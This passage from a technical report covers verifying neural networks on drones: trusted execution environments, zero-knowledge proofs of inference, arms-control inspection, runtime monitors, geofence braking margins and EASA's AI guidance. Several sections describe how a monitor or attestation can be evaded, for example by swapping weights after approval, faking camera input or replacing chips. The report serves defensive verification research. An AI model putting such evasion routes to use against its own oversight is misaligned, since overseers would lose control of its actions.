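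These rules concern memory and data leaks, and they say nothing about whether a label is right. But the same division would work for a network. A proof certificate suits a small memory, since a checker can read it one piece at a time. On a drone, the work might be divided like this:

1. The ground station searches for the proof and sends the weights together with the certificate.
2. A trusted application checks the certificate against the weights and the specification before the aircraft accepts the update.
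3. The detector runs under Linux on the graphics processor as usual.
4. A runtime monitor in the TEE compares each command with a few stated rules, such as a boundary or a speed limit, and either passes it to the flight controller or replaces it with a safe one.

The last step works only if the secure world controls the link to the flight controller, as it did on Habeeb and Chen's drone. Otherwise Linux could send commands that bypass the monitor. The secure world also needs its own source for the aircraft's position, or Linux could give it a false one. A few comparisons take microseconds, and a round trip between worlds took 0.11 ms in *MiniTEE*, so the monitor would fit easily into the 3 ms between frames.

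This arrangement still has a gap between the second and third steps. An intruder in Linux could wait until the trusted application has approved the weights and then load different ones onto the graphics processor. The monitor would block a command to leave the permitted area whichever network produced it, but it could not detect that the network had changed. It would also let the drone pursue a lorry anywhere inside the boundary.

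*Runtime Verification for Trustworthy Computing* (Abela, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) describes RV-TEE, a design that combines a TEE with a monitor running outside it. The monitor watches the traffic between trusted and ordinary software for calls in the wrong order or secrets being leaked. The team wants to keep the trusted code small and leaves moving the monitor inside the TEE for future work, warning that resources there are limited.

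They protect a monitor in the normal world by running it in a container, which separates it from other programs but cannot stop an intruder who controls the whole operating system. For that case, they propose a log that reveals tampering. A separate security chip generates a long random key before the log begins, and a copy goes to safe storage. An investigator can then authenticate every entry made before the intruder took control. The log would help after a flight but would not stop a bad command during it.

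Abela and colleagues measured a slowdown of at most a few hundredths of a percent, but they tested a chat program on a rented server, with pauses added to imitate people typing. A drone that makes 30 decisions a second has no such pauses, whereas most of the 13 or 20 seconds in each test was probably waiting time, which would hide any delay from a monitor.

### When someone else has the aircraft

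These designs protect against different attackers. Habeeb and Chen assume that the attacker can use only software. Kiri and colleagues also consider an attacker who has the device and copies its flash memory, so they encrypt the secret part of the network in storage, but they exclude attacks that modify the chip. Both teams, like Wilson and colleagues, exclude side channels, which leak secrets through, for example, the timing of a calculation or the power it uses. TEEs that share a processor with ordinary software are especially vulnerable to these leaks because both use the same caches and other circuits. According to Abela and colleagues, researchers have demonstrated practical attacks on SGX, AMD's equivalent and TrustZone. A separate security chip shares less with the main processor, but it takes longer to access and has far too little computing power to run a detector.

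The risk is greater when an attacker has the hardware, because TrustZone controls which software can reach a region of memory but does not by itself encrypt the data stored there. SGX does encrypt it. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, notes this weakness in TrustZone and describes research designs that add dedicated encryption circuits to the chip. Encryption makes an attack harder, but a well-equipped laboratory with a captured drone and no time limit may still succeed.

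An operator should therefore assume that someone will eventually extract the keys from a lost aircraft. If all the aircraft in a fleet share one signing key, losing one means that attestations from the others can no longer be trusted. If each aircraft has its own key, the ground station can reject the lost one's signatures as soon as it goes missing and still use the statements it received before then.

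## Can an outside party verify which network made a decision?

People outside the operator's organisation may also need to know which network a drone was running. An accident investigator may want to know whether a drone that hit a building was running the approved network. A customer who pays for inspection flights may want to know that the results came from the network in the contract and not from a cheaper one. A state that has signed an arms-control agreement may want to know which networks another state's drones are running. None of them has a reason to trust the operator, and the operator may refuse to show them the weights.

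Hardware attestation helps an outside party only if they trust the chip's maker and believe that nobody has extracted the key. A proof of inference relies on mathematics instead. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), it supports the claim that the result equals the output of the committed network on the declared input. The weights stay secret, and the input can too.

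Proofs of inference are for people who will never get the network's weights. An investigator with the legal power to demand the weights can rerun the network instead, which takes far less computation.

### From weights to a proof

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Commit.** Before the flight, the operator combines the weights with a random number and publishes a short fingerprint of the result, called a commitment. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the operator cannot later find different weights that fit it.
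2. **Translate.** The operator writes the network's calculation as a long list of equations, called constraints, that use only addition and multiplication.
3. **Prove.** For a given input, the operator's computer runs the network, fills in every intermediate number and produces a proof that the numbers satisfy all the equations.
4. **Verify.** The outsider's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the input and the output.

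Someone the outside party trusts also has to confirm at the start that the commitment is to the approved network. Otherwise, the proof shows only that the operator used the network it committed to, which may not be the approved one.

Matrix products suit this format well. Suppose a neuron has weights 3 and −2 and receives the inputs 5 and 4. Its weighted sum takes two steps: 0 + 3 × 5 = 15, then 15 + (−2) × 4 = 7. In the system that Maheri, Haddadi and Davidson, in *TeleSparse*, describe, each step fills one row of a table, and every row has to satisfy

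old total + weight × input = new total

Checking millions of rows one by one would be slow and would reveal the weights. The prover therefore turns each column into a polynomial, a formula that gives the column's first entry at one agreed point, its second entry at another, and so on. Call the polynomials for the four columns *A*, *W*, *X* and *B*, in the order of the equation above. If every row is correct, *A* + *WX* − *B* is zero at all the agreed points, so it must be a multiple of *Z*, the simplest polynomial that is zero at exactly those points:

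*A*(*t*) + *W*(*t*) *X*(*t*) − *B*(*t*) = *H*(*t*) *Z*(*t*)

The prover commits to all these polynomials, including *H*, before learning the random value of *t* at which the equation has to hold. If even one row is wrong, the two sides are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. These systems commonly choose *t* from about 2²⁵⁴ values. For a table of 16.8 million rows, a false proof would pass with a probability of less than one in 10⁶⁸, as long as nobody can break the commitments.

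### Why activation functions cost more

The equations use whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime, as hours wrap around on a clock. If the prime were 101, then 100 + 1 would be 0, so 100 would stand for −1. ReLU depends on whether its input is negative, but these numbers have no natural order, and no short formula made of additions and multiplications can test for this.

One solution is a range proof. To show that a number *v* lies between 0 and 65,535, the prover supplies its 16 binary digits. The prover then shows that each digit *b* satisfies *b*(*b* − 1) = 0, which is true only of 0 and 1, and that the digits, each multiplied by its power of two, add up to *v*. This takes 17 equations. To prove that *y* = ReLU(*z*), the prover shows that *y* and *y* − *z* are both in this range and that *y*(*y* − *z*) = 0. This takes 35 equations, whereas multiplying by a weight takes one.

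GELU and sigmoid need exponentials, which are even harder to handle in a proof, so many systems use a lookup table instead. The table lists every permitted input with its output, and the prover shows that each neuron's input and output appear together in it. Maheri and colleagues store numbers in steps of 1/4,096, so a table for inputs from −8 to 8 has about 65,000 entries. If a single neuron receives an input of 64, the table has to run from −64 to 64 and needs about 524,000 entries.

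Activation functions are also hard for formal verifiers, but for a different reason. Verifiers must cover every input in a set, so they use relaxations and splitting. A proof of inference concerns one input, and the prover already has each neuron's input and output. The difficulty is expressing the relationship between the two as additions and multiplications. With a lookup table, tanh takes no more work to prove than ReLU over the same range, although it is much harder for a verifier.

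### Two attempts to make the proofs cheaper

TeleSparse changes the network before proving anything about it. It sets the half of the weights that matter least to zero, and each zero removes a row from the table. It also rescales neurons to remove extreme inputs, so the lookup table can be much smaller. With ReLU, rescaling leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*) for any positive number *c*. For example, the weights into a neuron can be divided by 10 if the weights out of it are multiplied by 10. For GELU the equation is only approximately true, so the program also penalises changes to the output.

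On ResNet-20, a small image classifier, these changes cut the prover's memory use by 67%, from 120.2 to 39.8 GB, and the proving time by 46%, from 564 to 307 seconds. Accuracy in the proof system fell from 67.9% to 67.2%. Rescaling alone cut memory use by 39% on ResNet-20 but only 0.5% on MobileNetV1, another image classifier.

Like most such systems, TeleSparse uses fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point. *Zero-Knowledge AI Inference with High Precision* (Riasi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZIP, a system that proves calculations in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic. The prover computes the activation function GELU in full precision, then shows that the result is close to that of a simple polynomial taken from a table with 70 entries. One GELU takes about 5,800 constraints, compared with an estimated 6.8 million for writing out the whole floating-point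 calculation.

The permitted difference leaves a dishonest operator some room to deviate. Riasi and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the limit keeps the deviation small. In the tests, the limit was 0.09% for two of the activation functions but 9% for GELU, and an error of up to 9% at every GELU might be enough to change the label on a borderline image.

Floating-point arithmetic also makes matrix products require a lot of computation. Multiplying two 64-bit floating-point numbers takes about 45,000 logic gates in a design the team cites, because the circuit has to multiply the digits, add the exponents, and then normalise and round the result. On mini-BERT, a small language model, the matrix products and other linear steps took 34.5 of the 37 hours. On LeNet-5, a tiny network that reads handwritten digits, they took less than one of the 21 minutes.

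Networks lose widely varying amounts of accuracy when converted to fixed-point numbers. ResNet-20 lost 0.8 percentage points when Maheri and colleagues converted it, whereas mini-BERT's accuracy fell from 85.7% to 77.1% in the ZIP team's test.

### The numbers beside a drone's computer

Maheri and colleagues used a server with 32 virtual processor cores and 1 TB of memory, and Riasi and colleagues used one with a 48-core Intel Xeon and 512 GB. Neither team reports measurements on a drone or an embedded board.

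| Network | Measured by | Time to prove one result | Peak memory | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Maheri and colleagues | 5.1 min | 39.8 GB | 2.5 ms |
| MobileNetV1 | Maheri and colleagues | 6.0 min | 56.7 GB | 2.7 ms |
| Tiny-ViT, in 24 parts | Maheri and colleagues | 5.8 h | 357 GB per part | 4.1 ms per part |
| LeNet-5 with GELU | Riasi and colleagues | 20.7 min | not reported | 5.9 min |
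| mini-BERT | Riasi and colleagues | 37 h | not reported | 51 min |

The Swedish drone's board has 8 GB of memory, a fifth of what it takes to prove one result from ResNet-20, a network that works on images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Even if the board had enough memory and were as fast as the server, the drone would fly 6 km and process about 9,200 more frames before the proof was finished.

Tiny-ViT, an image classifier, is a better guide to the computing resources needed to prove a detector's computation. It needs about 5.5 billion operations per image, while Ultralytics lists 8.7 billion for the detector YOLOv8 Nano. Proving Tiny-ViT's computation in one piece would take more than 10 TB of memory, so the team split it into 24 parts and proved them separately.

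Riasi and colleagues describe ZIP as an unoptimised prototype and expect large improvements. They suggest that custom chips might speed up proving by a factor of 600, which would cut the proving time for LeNet-5 to about two seconds. But LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, while the drone's detector has roughly three million.

The proof also has to be for the same network the drone ran in flight. If the drone ran the original detector, a version with half the weights removed may produce a different output. To rely on a proof of the reduced version, the operator would have to fly that version and repeat any earlier tests on it. ZIP's 64-bit arithmetic also differs from that of a typical drone, because detectors on small boards usually use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A network that uses 8-bit integers and fixed rounding rules would be the easiest to match. Its weighted sums translate directly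 into constraints, although each rounding step needs a range proof or a lookup.

### Proving only some decisions, after landing

The prover can run off the aircraft. During the flight, the drone only needs to record the evidence in a form that nobody can change later. For each frame, it could compute a 32-byte hash covering the image, the detector's output and the network version, then send the hash to someone outside the operator's control and keep the image on board. At 30 frames a second, the hashes would take 7.7 kbit/s, about an eighth of the telemetry radio's default rate.

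After landing, a server can prove that the committed network gives the recorded output for the recorded image. If the operator substituted a more favorable image after an accident, its hash would not match the recorded hash. But the hashes are useless if the drone is destroyed along with its images.

Such a proof shows only that the committed network would have given the same answer, not that the aircraft ran it. An intruder could also log the correct answer and send the flight controller a different command, so an investigator still has to compare the log with the path the drone flew.

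Proving every frame is out of the question. A one-hour flight has 108,000 frames, which would take more than a year at ResNet-20's speed on one server. A random sample of 100 would take eight and a half hours. If a proportion *f* of the frames came from a different network and gave different answers, a sample of *k* frames would include at least one of them with a probability of

1 − (1 − *f*)*ᵏ*

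For *f* = 5% and *k* = 100, this is 99.4%. The outsider has to choose the sample, and do so only after receiving the hashes. Otherwise, the operator could prepare the frames that will be checked.

Random sampling fails against an attacker who needs only one wrong answer. If one of 108,000 frames has a false result, a sample of 100 has less than a 0.1% chance of including it. The operator should therefore also prove every frame on which the drone chose or changed its target. There may be only a handful in a flight. If each proof took as long as Tiny-ViT's, ten would keep one server busy for about two and a half days, and accident investigators can easily wait that long.

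### When the outsider is another state

Arms control is the hardest case because the operator is a state that can build its own hardware and has strong reasons to hide how its weapons work. Nuclear weapons inspectors can at least measure something physical. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told the missiles apart by their neutron emissions. Fujimoto and Benz argue that no comparable measurement exists for AI systems. A drone that waits for a person's approval before it attacks may differ only in software from one that does not.

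In 2013, Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a "glass box", a protected record of each engagement that could later show that a person had been in control. A state could hand over a hash of the record after each engagement, keep the record itself secret and open it only if another state challenged that engagement. This would document the human decision without revealing the network, so it would not need a proof of inference.

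Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Part III*, the last of three reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. They propose putting a second processor next to an AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, to report on what the chip does or restrict it. The reports are mainly about data centres, but Aarne and Petrie suggest that the technology could also be used in drones. A state could then show that its drones require a human in the loop or follow certain laws of war, or that a particular drone is not military. Aarne and Petrie call the application to weapons "quite speculative".

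This approach avoids the computation that cryptographic proofs require, but both sides have to trust the extra processor. For data centres, Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply one processor, with the device locking if their outputs differ. That would be harder to accept in a weapon, because one side could use a hidden flaw to ground the other's aircraft during a war.

#### Faking what the camera sees

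A proof of inference covers only the declared input, so a verifier also needs evidence that the input was real. An operator could feed the network a recorded video before the drone computes any hash. A camera that signs its images would prevent this. So would the design by Kiri and colleagues in which one locked function reads the camera and runs the network, though neither would detect a screen held in front of the lens.

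Faked records are less of a concern for accident investigators than for inspectors checking a state's drones. An operator rarely knows in advance that a flight will end in an accident, so sending hashes during the flight leaves it little opportunity to fake the record. A state that wants to deceive inspectors, however, can stage a whole flight. Inspectors could make staging harder by comparing the images with radar tracks or satellite pictures, but the state would then have to reveal where its drones fly.

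#### Switching the checks off

A state can comply for years and stop on the day a war begins. Aarne and Petrie raise this objection and reply that verification can still be stable if both sides want it and each can respond in kind when the other stops. Their reply is plausible in peacetime, when refusing verification would serve as a warning, but weaker once fighting starts, because a state that gains from a surprise attack may not mind losing the agreement.

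Their stronger answer is to design the AI chip so that it cannot run software that breaks the rules. But the state could then replace the chip. Their open questions include how to prevent that in a drone, and how to let other states confirm that it has been prevented without learning too much about the weapon. The problem is serious for the Swedish drone because its mission computer is a small commercial module that anyone can buy.

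Inspecting drones at the factory would help only if the inspectors examined many of them. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests on about one in 1,000 of the protected devices that leave a factory. These tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one compromised device if there were 1,000 of them, but less than a 10% chance if there were 100. Even 100 drones that ignore the rules could matter a great deal in an attack.

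Other work on verification gives little reason to expect more. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that states could eventually verify rules on AI, but it deliberately considers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to govern AI systems in use and finds none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the system itself. Those ratings rest on evidence from commercial providers, not from hardware on aircraft. A state that builds and stores its own drones probably has even more freedom to tamper with them.

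#### Turning law into a test

A processor can check that someone pressed a button before the drone released a weapon, but it cannot easily check that the person understood the picture, had time to think or would have felt free to refuse. An operator who approves 200 targets in an hour would pass the same test as one who studies each target for ten minutes. A rule could set a minimum time before each approval, such as 30 seconds, but the operator could look away until it had passed.

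Compliance with the laws of war is even harder to verify, because an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which depends on facts that may not be in the image. Aarne and Petrie leave open how to translate such commitments into rules that a machine can check. They also point out that it would be hard for a chip to detect whether it is controlling a drone at all, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Baker and colleagues take the technical rules as given and leave to separate research the question of whether those rules achieve what the states intended.

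The rules that can be translated without losing their meaning are likely to be narrow, such as a boundary the drone must not cross, a list of permitted network versions or a signed approval before each release.

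## What do runtime monitors check instead, and what do aviation authorities accept?

An aircraft can check in microseconds whether it is about to cross a boundary, because the check needs only its position and speed. A runtime monitor runs checks like this throughout the flight without examining how the neural network reached its decisions. Engineers can therefore verify the monitor, which is a much smaller program, instead of the network.

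### A monitor and something to fall back on

A monitor that only raises an alarm leaves the aircraft flying toward the boundary. Runtime assurance adds a way out. It has four parts:

1. An unverified controller, such as the Swedish drone's detector and steering code, proposes a command.
2. A monitor works out whether the command would keep the aircraft safe.
3. A fallback, which engineers have verified, offers a simple safe command such as hovering.
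4. A switch passes on the proposed command if the monitor accepts it, and the fallback's command if not.

The logic behind this arrangement comes from de Niza, Andersson and Moreno, in *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*. A drone inside its boundary is not necessarily safe, because it may be moving too fast to stop. They therefore define a smaller set of states, *C*. From every state *s* in *C*, at least one command keeps the drone in *C* until the next check. If μ(*s*) is a set of such commands and α is the command that the controller proposes, the switch sends

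α if α is in μ(*s*), and otherwise any command from μ(*s*)

A drone that starts in *C* is still there after one check, and therefore after every later check in the flight. The proof requires no assumptions about the neural network, but it does rely on an accurate description of how the drone moves and on the monitor finishing every check on time.

### How far from the boundary must the drone brake?

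In the geofence example that de Niza and colleagues use, the monitor steps in when the distance to the boundary is no more than the stopping distance plus the distance flown in one control period. A real drone also needs an allowance for old and inaccurate position readings. If *v* is its speed, *a* its braking, *T* the total delay and *e* the largest position error, it has to start braking at a distance of

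*d* = *v*²/(2*a*) + *vT* + *e*

Suppose the Swedish drone flies straight at the boundary at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its position reading may be wrong by 3 m and 100 ms old, and the monitor runs every 33 ms, so the total delay *T* is 0.133 seconds. The drone needs 40 m to brake and covers 2.7 m during the delay. With 3 m added for the position error, the switch must happen 45.7 m from the boundary.

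| Speed | Braking distance | Flown during the delay | Position error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 1.3 m | 3 m | 14.3 m |
| 20 m/s | 40 m | 2.7 m | 3 m | 45.7 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 4.0 m | 3 m | 97.0 m |

Most of the distance is braking distance, which quadruples when speed doubles. A slow monitor also adds distance. If the total delay were one second, the drone flying at 20 m/s would have to switch 63 m from the boundary.

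These figures are a little optimistic. The unverified controller might accelerate toward the boundary during the delay, and an acceleration of 5 m/s² would raise the 45.7 m to 48.4 m. If a tailwind instead cut the braking to 4 m/s², the 45.7 m would rise to 55.7 m. Engineers therefore have to calculate with the worst braking they expect, not the average.

Large margins also reduce the usable airspace. A crude monitor that always uses a speed of 20 m/s in every direction keeps the drone 45.7 m from all four sides, which leaves 30% of a 200 m square usable. A better monitor uses the drone's actual speed toward each side, so a slow drone can fly close to the edge.

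### When the monitor itself is late

De Niza and colleagues add a second fallback that depends only on the clock, to guarantee an answer on time. The operating system gives the task a fixed amount of processor time in each period and keeps a small part in reserve. If the task has not finished when the rest runs out, a short verified routine uses the reserve to trigger a safe action. The Swedish drone's detector leaves 3 ms free, of which the check might get 2.9 ms and the routine 0.1 ms.

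The team tested this on a small, laptop-controlled Parrot drone. A person with an Xbox controller took the place of a neural network, since a person's commands are also unpredictable at design time. Six cameras in the laboratory tracked the drone's position. The team wrote the monitor as logical formulas and ran them in the theorem prover Z3, so that they could verify the monitor and combine several monitors. Storing earlier results made Z3 faster, but the team never obtained a guaranteed limit on its running time. When a check took too long, the timing routine made the drone hover, and it stayed inside the boundary.

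The paper gives no figures for how often this happened. Checking a rectangular boundary takes only four comparisons, so a purpose-built monitor would probably have met every deadline. The test is more useful as a warning about putting a general theorem prover in the control loop.

A command that arrives after the timeout is also a hazard, because it is based on old sensor readings. At 20 m/s, a command three periods late assumes a position 2 m behind the drone's true one. Engineers have to decide in advance whether to discard such commands.

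### From a sentence to one bit of memory

Rules about time, such as "only if a detection came first", need more than a comparison of distances. NASA's *Monitoring ICAROUS* project set out to generate monitors for such rules automatically. ICAROUS is open-source software that flies unmanned aircraft without constant human supervision, and Dutle, Titolo and colleagues (2020), in *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight*, describe how a written requirement becomes a program:

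1. A person writes the rule in a restricted form of English, with fixed places for the flight mode, the condition, the timing and the required behaviour.
2. A tool called FRET translates it into temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds at different times.
3. A prototype called Ogma translates the formula into the language of Copilot, a monitoring tool.
4. Copilot generates C code, which runs alongside ICAROUS.

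Their example requires an aircraft in flight to stay at least 250 ft horizontally or 50 ft vertically from any other aircraft. If *h* and *v* are the two distances in feet, the formula is

H(flying → (*h* > 250 or *v* > 50))

where H means "at every moment so far" and the arrow means "if … then". The monitor does not have to store every moment so far. It needs one bit, which starts as true and which it updates at each step:

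ok = previous ok and (not flying, or *h* > 250, or *v* > 50)

The restricted English matters because a single word can change the rule. Dutle and colleagues describe the corresponding ICAROUS setting as 250 ft horizontally and 50 ft vertically. Read literally, the "and" requires both separations, so an aircraft ten miles away at the same height would raise the alarm.

Rules with time limits need a counter. Suppose the Swedish drone may steer at a target only if it has detected one above the confidence threshold within the last two seconds. The monitor sets the counter to zero on each frame with such a detection and adds one on each frame without one. If the drone is steering at a target while the counter is above 60, it has broken the rule. The counter can stop at 61, so it fits in one byte.

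Some rules need a longer record. To check whether the drone was above 50 m exactly one minute ago, the monitor must keep one bit for each of the last 1,800 frames, or 225 bytes. Engineers still know before take-off how much memory the monitor will need. Unlike a model checker, a monitor follows only the events that actually happen.

Copilot generates monitors in C that never request extra memory while running and take a predictable amount of time. Even a Pixhawk flight controller would have room for many of them.

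No runtime monitor can detect a violation of a rule that only requires something to happen eventually. A drone that is still in the air has not yet broken the rule "the drone eventually lands", however long it has been flying. The rule needs a deadline, such as "the drone lands within 60 seconds of a low-battery warning".

The project was still in progress in 2020, and Dutle and colleagues report no flights. They planned for a violation to alert the operator, who would then return the aircraft to a safe state. Operators usually install ICAROUS once and change only its settings between flights, but a new rule produces new code that someone has to build into the aircraft's software before take-off. The team's partial solution was to install common monitors in advance and let operators fill in the distances and heights.

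### Keeping the monitor away from faulty software

A monitor that runs under the same operating system as the detector can crash with it. One remedy is to build the monitor as a circuit. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software* (2019), a thesis from Virginia Tech, puts a separate monitor for each temporal-logic rule on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The monitors may read the same sensors as the flight software, but they act only if the drone breaks a rule, and then they keep enforcing a correction.

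The thesis demonstrates this on an off-the-shelf drone without physically modifying it. A software crash or malicious code cannot stop such a circuit, and because the circuits run in parallel, adding a rule need not slow down the existing ones. But if the monitor and the flight software share a faulty sensor, both will get the wrong reading.

Another remedy is to divide the software with seL4, a very small operating-system core mathematically proven to stop programs in separate compartments from interfering with each other. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (Amorim, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) puts the network drivers in one compartment and the flight-control software in another, with a monitor called DATUM between them to check every command from the ground station. An attacker who takes over a network driver therefore cannot bypass the monitor. A trusted execution environment could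 protect a monitor in a similar way.

The attacks in their tests use legitimate commands. MAVLink, a widely used language for controlling drones, has more than 300 of them, and some are dangerous at the wrong moment:

- The PX4 autopilot limits how fast a drone may tip forwards or backwards to 220 degrees a second by default, but the ground station can raise the limit to 1,800. Earlier research had shown that 221 was enough for a crash if two other settings were high.
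- The ArduPilot autopilot would open a drone's parachute during a climb, although its own documentation rules this out.
- A drone that received more waypoints than the ground station had announced could later fly part of an old mission.

The monitor detected all three attacks when the team sent it the messages. The proposed fix for the first attack needs more work. Amorim and colleagues suggest a limit proportional to the product of three other settings, but one of those is zero by default, so the formula would forbid all tipping. With positive settings and weights, it would allow faster tipping as the settings rise, although high settings contributed to the crash.

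They measured the cost in simulation, on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory:

| Set-up | ArduPilot memory | ArduPilot delay per message | PX4 memory | PX4 delay per message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Linux | 39 MB | 3.4 ms | 90 MB | 1.0 ms |
| With seL4 | 71 MB | 3.8 ms | 121 MB | 6.7 ms |
| With seL4 and the monitor | 85 MB | 4.1 ms | 135 MB | 6.9 ms |

The monitor added about 14 MB of memory and about 0.25 ms of delay, which is within the measurement uncertainty. Most of the extra delay came from separating the compartments, and the team thinks better code could reduce it. Even in 6.9 ms, an aircraft flying at 20 m/s travels only 14 cm. The memory needed would be too much for a Pixhawk but not for a Jetson.

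A strict monitor can also block a useful command. Amorim and colleagues mention a skilled pilot who breaks the rules by opening the parachute to slow the drone and avoid a head-on crash.

### The lorry again

None of these monitors would detect that the vehicle in the snow is a lorry, because a monitor can check only the data from its sensors and the other software. If the detector outputs "radar vehicle, 0.9", the drone still satisfies the rule that it may steer only after a confident detection. False satellite signals cause a similar problem. If they place the drone 100 m farther inside the boundary than it is, it will brake too late.

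A monitor can sometimes detect a wrong label indirectly, because the Swedish drone's distance estimate depends on the label. Suppose the drone mistakes a lorry 3 m high for a radar vehicle 4 m high. At a true distance of 300 m, it will estimate 400 m. After it flies 100 m closer, it will estimate 267 m. The estimate has fallen by 133 m during a flight of 100 m, which cannot be right if the vehicle is parked. A monitor could find this mismatch with a single subtraction. But a moving vehicle could cause the same mismatch, and the check would miss a mislabelled lorry that was as tall as the radar vehicle.

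Timing is another weakness. If the Swedish drone and a light aircraft approach each other at a combined 70 m/s, they cover NASA's 250 ft in about 1.1 seconds. An operator alerted at that distance has almost no time to react, so a useful monitor has to predict where the aircraft will be.

*A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for such a monitor. Calculating a region that contains every path a drone could take over the next 5 to 20 seconds is too slow to do in flight, so the paper proposes calculating beforehand how far the drone could move for each range of speeds and accelerations, and storing the results. In flight, the monitor would look up the entry for the drone's current speed and acceleration and add it to the drone's current position.

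This works best when movement along each axis is independent of the others. With 50 ranges of speed and 50 of acceleration, a table for one axis has 2,500 entries for each look-ahead time. A table covering all three axes together would have about 16 billion.

The proposed monitor would also report how close the drone is to breaking a rule. For the separation rule above, the margin is the larger of *h* − 250 and *v* − 50, so an aircraft 300 ft away horizontally and 20 ft higher has a margin of 50 ft. A falling margin gives an earlier warning than a yes-or-no answer. The plan covers only fixed obstacles, boundaries and aircraft whose movements are known in advance, and leaves unpredictable aircraft to later research.

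Looking farther ahead produces more false alarms, as it did in the satellite simulation by Henzinger and colleagues. Each false alarm interrupts the flight, and operators may switch off a monitor that interrupts flights often.

The fallback also has to be safe wherever the drone happens to be. Hovering is a good choice over an empty field, but a poor one with a nearly flat battery, in the path of a helicopter or in a wind faster than the drone can fly. Two monitors can also conflict. The geofence monitor may require the drone to brake when it has to keep going to avoid an aircraft approaching from behind. If no command is safe under every rule, μ(*s*) is empty and the proof fails. ICAROUS has separate software to find manoeuvres that resolve several conflicts at once. If no such manoeuvre exists, the drone has to follow an order of priority between the rules that was set before the flight.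 For example, crossing the geofence at the edge of an empty field is usually better than colliding with another aircraft.

### Has the network seen anything like this before?

Another kind of monitor checks whether the network's input falls within the range of images on which engineers measured its accuracy, because that measurement may mean little for an image outside the range. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the Swiss company Daedalean, makes this check an essential condition for any guarantee of performance on new data. The report is not binding guidance.

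A common method compares numbers from one of the network's inner layers with their values on the training images. If *f* is the list of numbers for the new image, μ is now their average over the training images and Σ is a table of how they vary together, the distance *D* is given by

*D*² = (*f* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − μ)

For a single number, *D* is how many standard deviations it lies from the average. If the average is 5 and the standard deviation is 1, an image that produces a 9 has a distance of 4. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a chosen threshold. For a layer of 256 numbers, the stored table takes up 262 kB. The calculation takes about 66,000 multiplications, a tiny fraction of the detector's work, and would easily fit into 3 ms.

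Baheri and colleagues list a slower alternative from earlier research. The software runs the network several times, switching off different random neurons each time, and treats widely varying answers as a sign of uncertainty. Ten runs of the Swedish detector would take 0.3 seconds, during which the aircraft would fly 6 m.

Such a monitor can wrongly reject a familiar image or wrongly accept an unfamiliar one. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass, then report how many unfamiliar ones also pass. Measured rates for drones in flight are hard to find. At 30 frames per second, rejecting 5% of familiar images would cause three false alarms every two seconds. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could wrongly reject only one frame in 108,000.

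Waiting for five alarms in a row would reduce false alarms but delay a real one by 0.17 seconds. If the errors were independent, there would be about one false alarm in 30 hours, but successive frames look nearly the same, so a monitor that wrongly rejects one will probably reject the next few too.

The rate of missed images is harder to measure because it depends on which unfamiliar images the testers choose. A monitor that reliably detects heavy fog may not detect a new kind of camouflage. The classifier can also label an unfamiliar image correctly or mislabel a familiar one, such as an ordinary lorry in ordinary snow.

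### What the authorities have published

Aviation authorities have produced more plans and drafts than rules for AI on aircraft. European aviation law leaves military aircraft to national governments, so EASA's rules would not apply to the Swedish drone, though they would apply to a civil inspection drone with similar software. EASA's terms of reference for its AI rules list manufacturers of unmanned aircraft among those affected.

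In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels of AI. At Level 0, AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person, and at Level 2 it acts under human oversight. At Level 3 it acts with little or no real-time human intervention. A drone that selects and pursues targets by itself would be Level 3.

| Document | Latest status | Subject |
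|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposal, 10 November 2025 | Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, 3 June 2026 | Adds Level 3 |
| FAA Roadmap for AI Safety Assurance | Plan, 2024 | How the American authority intends to develop its approach |
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft, with target dates in 2026 | Developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning |
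| ASTM F3269 | Voluntary standard, 2017, revised 2021 | Runtime assurance |

EASA's November 2025 proposal, drafted in response to the European Union's AI Act, is the closest of the agency's documents to law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports a three-month consultation. The proposal covers only Levels 1 and 2, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, so it does not yet apply to aircraft that decide alone. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal has to connect the general requirements to existing aviation rules.

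Level 3 appears only in the draft concept paper. According to a notice from EASA (2026), Level 3 covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent, and the draft also adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August 2026.

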